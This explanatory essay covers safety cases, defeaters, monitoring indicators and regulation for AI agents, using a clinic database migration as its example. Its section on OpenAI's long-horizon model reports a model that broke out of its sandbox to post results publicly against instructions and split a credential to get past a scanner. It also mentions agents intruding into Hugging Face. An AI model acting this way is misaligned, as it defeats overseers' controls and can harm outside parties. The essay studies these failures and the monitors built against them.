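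PLANEX tested only the conditions that the rest of the plan needed, so irrelevant changes didn't interrupt the robot. Rodionov's executor compares the whole screen, so it can stop for differences that don't matter, but it can also catch a change that nobody thought to list. Comparing everything is practical in a game with fixed rules and a complete picture of the board, but a clinic has no complete picture to compare, and much of what happens there varies from day to day.

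### The clinic's plan with predictions attached

Here is how the manager could have written the approval, again with invented details.

| What has to be true | What somebody should see | When | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is faithful | All 40,000 records match in every field | Before the booking page switches | Repeat the copy |
| The booking page works with the new system | Five trial bookings appear there | Within an hour of the switch | Switch back |
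| Patients can still book | At least 70 new bookings | Within 24 hours of the switch | Switch back |
| Nothing else uses the old database | No program connects to it | For 24 hours after the switch | Don't delete it; find out what the program does |
| The deletion worked | The old database no longer opens | Straight after the deletion | Stop and tell the manager |

The figure of 70 allows for ordinary variation. If the clinic gets 100 bookings on an average day and patients book independently of each other, fewer than one day in a thousand will have under 70. A fault that lost half the bookings would almost always stop the plan on the first day.

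The fourth row could have exposed the reminder fault before the deletion if the service appeared in the connection log each evening. Nobody needed to think of text messages to write this row, because the prediction is that *no* program will connect, including unlisted ones. The prediction also follows directly from what the deletion requires, as the backward reasoning for PLANEX shows. The manager had relied on the same assumption but had not attached an observation to it.

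All the other rows would have come out as predicted. A row that said "no complaints within 24 hours" probably would have too, because the only patients to miss a text before the deletion were those who booked after the switch for an appointment the next day. There might have been two or three of them, and people who have just booked hardly notice a missing reminder.

The fourth row can fail too. If an outside company sent the reminders from a nightly copy of the database, the log would show only a copying program, which an agent could easily dismiss as a routine backup. The plan therefore has to stop for any connection, even one that looks harmless. A 24-hour log is also even less likely than a week-long one to show a program that reads the database once a year.

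Someone other than the agent should keep this record, since an agent that can edit its predictions can change them to match what happened. A vague prediction, such as "the move should go smoothly", is almost as easy to defend afterwards as an edited one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A table like this covers one plan. Suppose the company that makes the clinic's agent wants to sell it to thousands of clinics, and so needs a standing reason to believe that its plans are safe. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write a *safety case* for this purpose. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It has three kinds of component:

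- A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent deletes data that a service still needs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 moves".
- An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it might be that the agent deletes a database only after a week without connections, and that every service connects at least once a week.
- *Evidence* is what the argument relies on, such as test results, or the records of 3,000 earlier moves.

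According to Lee and colleagues, a traditional safety case is largely settled from the time engineers validate the system until the design changes or the next certification is due. A safety case for an AI system is harder to settle. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue instead that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. And when a company builds on another company's language model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so the evidence no longer describes the system in use.

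### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may collect only the evidence that favours it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, and the obvious way to test whether an argument is defensible is to try to refute it.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this attack part of the method. To reduce confirmation bias, it asks for an active search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Somebody may even write a counter-case, which argues that the system does not have the properties claimed for it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), on using a language model to come up with such doubts, distinguishes three kinds. These are examples for the company's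 safety case:

| Defeater | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Four of the last 1,000 clinics lost a service after the deletion |
| Undermining | The evidence | The agent wrote the records of the 3,000 moves itself, and would not have seen a missing text |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Some services connect only once a year, so a quiet week doesn't show that nothing uses the database |

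An undercutting defeater can leave a gap in the argument even if nothing has gone wrong and all 3,000 records are accurate.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team then gathers evidence and either refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. The case is incomplete and does not support its main claim until the team has done this for every potential defeater. A new doubt reopens the case even after the system is deployed. Because a team may face many doubts at once, the paper also proposes a way to decide which to investigate first.

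*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the standard in Assurance 2.0 is a practical version of what philosophers call indefeasibility. Roughly, a belief is indefeasible if no further information would overturn it. A claim about a clinic cannot strictly meet this standard, so in practice the team can only say that it has looked hard for doubts and found none that would change the decision.

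The search for defeaters can be biased. A team under pressure can refute the easy doubts and accept the awkward ones as residual, and its list of doubts can be as incomplete as the manager's list of services. Having outsiders write the counter-case helps with both problems. Recording who accepted each residual doubt and what observation would reopen it also helps, because it turns the doubt into a prediction like those in the clinic's table.

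### Safety performance indicators

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has promoted using *safety performance indicators* to connect a safety case to what happens on the road. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has had an accident.

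The company could count the clinics that report a lost service within three months of a deletion, but this indicator would be slow. If the true rate is 1 in 200 and the company moves 50 clinics a month, it will wait about four months on average for the first affected clinic, plus the time somebody there takes to notice. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), which feeds such indicators into a safety case, acknowledges that several of them update infrequently.

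A faster indicator would test an assumption behind the argument instead of measuring the harm. The assumption is that every service connects to the old database at least once a week. The company could leave that database switched on for three months at 40 clinics and count the services that connected after more than a week without doing so. Even one would disprove the assumption before anybody lost anything.

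Subjective logic, the method in that paper's title, keeps a lack of evidence separate from mixed evidence. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. In a common version, after *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no observations, *u* is 1. With 49 observations supporting the claim and 49 against it, *b* and *d* are both 0.49 and *u* is 0.02. A single probability might be 50 per cent in both cases, but the sensible responses differ. In the first case the company needs to collect evidence, while in the second it already has plenty, which shows that the claim is wrong about half the time.

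Indicators measure only what somebody thought of measuring, so a harm that nobody foresaw can leave all of them unchanged. Broad indicators reduce this problem. The company could phone a random sample of patients and ask whether anything has changed at their clinic, rather than whether they got their reminders. The count of all connections to an old database is also a broad indicator. But broad indicators will miss some harms too, and when the company discovers one, it should fix the damage and ask why the case did not account for it.

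### What reopens the case, and who decides

In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would revise these cases throughout a system's life, using partly automated tools. Lee and colleagues build on this idea by linking the claims in a case to live measurements. They propose three tools: one for developers to build and update the case, one for government bodies or accredited outsiders to examine it, and a registry where auditors can compare versions. They designed these tools so that the developer isn't the only one who decides whether its case still holds.

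A change in the agent can require reassessing the case even if no indicator has changed. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, has users decide beforehand which events will require a new validation. Riskier agents need closer monitoring, and their users need more evidence. Risk depends on how independently the agent acts, whether people can reverse its actions and inspect its workings, and how it could affect patients.

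Burugupalli and colleagues count every action the agent could plausibly reach if a control failed, including those it has no permission to take. If the clinic's agent has a password that opens every database in the building, for example, they count deleting them all as an action it could reach. They also treat human review as a safeguard that needs testing, so having a reviewer doesn't by itself lower the starting risk. They have applied the framework to four kinds of work, but say someone still needs to test whether different assessors would reach the same results.

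In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for what happens while an alarm is still in dispute, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the staff responsible have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Unresolved doubt is therefore a reason to pause, which is the reverse of how most organisations treat a warning. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

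### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real revision to an assessment. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model went through OpenAI's usual evaluations before a limited group of staff began using it under monitoring. It then did things the evaluations had not covered.

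In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later records.

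In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote openly that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the result is not.

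OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. After finding that its models tended to lose track of their instructions during long tasks, it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session so far and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

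This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed some of the failures it had seen, but weaker evidence about those it hadn't, because the replays came from the same incidents that prompted the changes. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or how many the monitor missed. One of the low-severity cases was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out. If OpenAI rated this low-severity because nothing happened, it made the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's students.

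In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candour, but doubted the remedy. He argued that this approach can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch one symptom after another. Rodionov's agent may have failed for a similar reason when it kept adjusting a wrong model.

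OpenAI can reply that the training on remembering instructions dealt with a cause of these failures. Forgetting might explain why a model ignores an instruction it received hours earlier, but it doesn't explain the disguised credential, because that model knew about the scanner and said it was evading it.

Later events give Mowshowitz's worry some support. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in a network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Both incidents took place in research environments, whereas the July changes concerned staff use of one model. An assessment repaired for one setting may need separate repairs for the next.

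### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

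According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

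Giving each person a veto makes stopping easier than continuing. If three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a bad run, and they judge independently, at least one will veto it 87.5 per cent of the time. If each also wrongly rejects one good run in ten, together they will block about 27 per cent of good runs. But the reviewers would all read the same safety case, so they would tend to miss the same things.

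The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under the guidelines, developers would also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, and track how often models recognise that they are in a test. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the internal or public use of a model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz notes that the guidelines ask for written dissents before a run, in which people imagine how it might go wrong. He would let the board and technical staff veto a run too, and would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. That definition would have settled how to classify the command that timed out.

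By November, OpenAI had begun to put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control works at the level of the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch. Rodionov's executor lacked this independence because the agent could bypass it.

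Four outside organisations have agreed to test parts of OpenAI's argument. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- if a model reasoned about it, people could detect that reasoning.

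Each of these claims could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that the assessors get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The last of Apollo's claims is especially important because the evidence for the other three is much weaker if models can hide what they are doing. OpenAI also seems to consider it important. On 30 November, it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

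### The European Union's AI Act

OpenAI's guidelines are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires similar checks before and after sale. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, it must complete a conformity assessment, which tests whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 then requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to evaluate whether the system still complies. The company must write the monitoring plan in advance and include it in the system's technical documentation.

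For many high-risk systems, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It must take corrective action if it has reason to think the system no longer complies. A substantial change requires a new assessment. National authorities can step in if the company doesn't act. An agent that only moves appointment records would probably not count as high-risk.

Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing safety laws cover.

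Burugupalli and colleagues compared the Act with other standards and guidance relevant to drug development. They found that these sources cover monitoring and change control fairly well, but few explain how to reconstruct what an agent did between receiving its task and delivering a result, including which tools it used and which decisions it left to people. A company following such guidance could learn that its agent had failed without being able to tell which claim in its assessment to correct.
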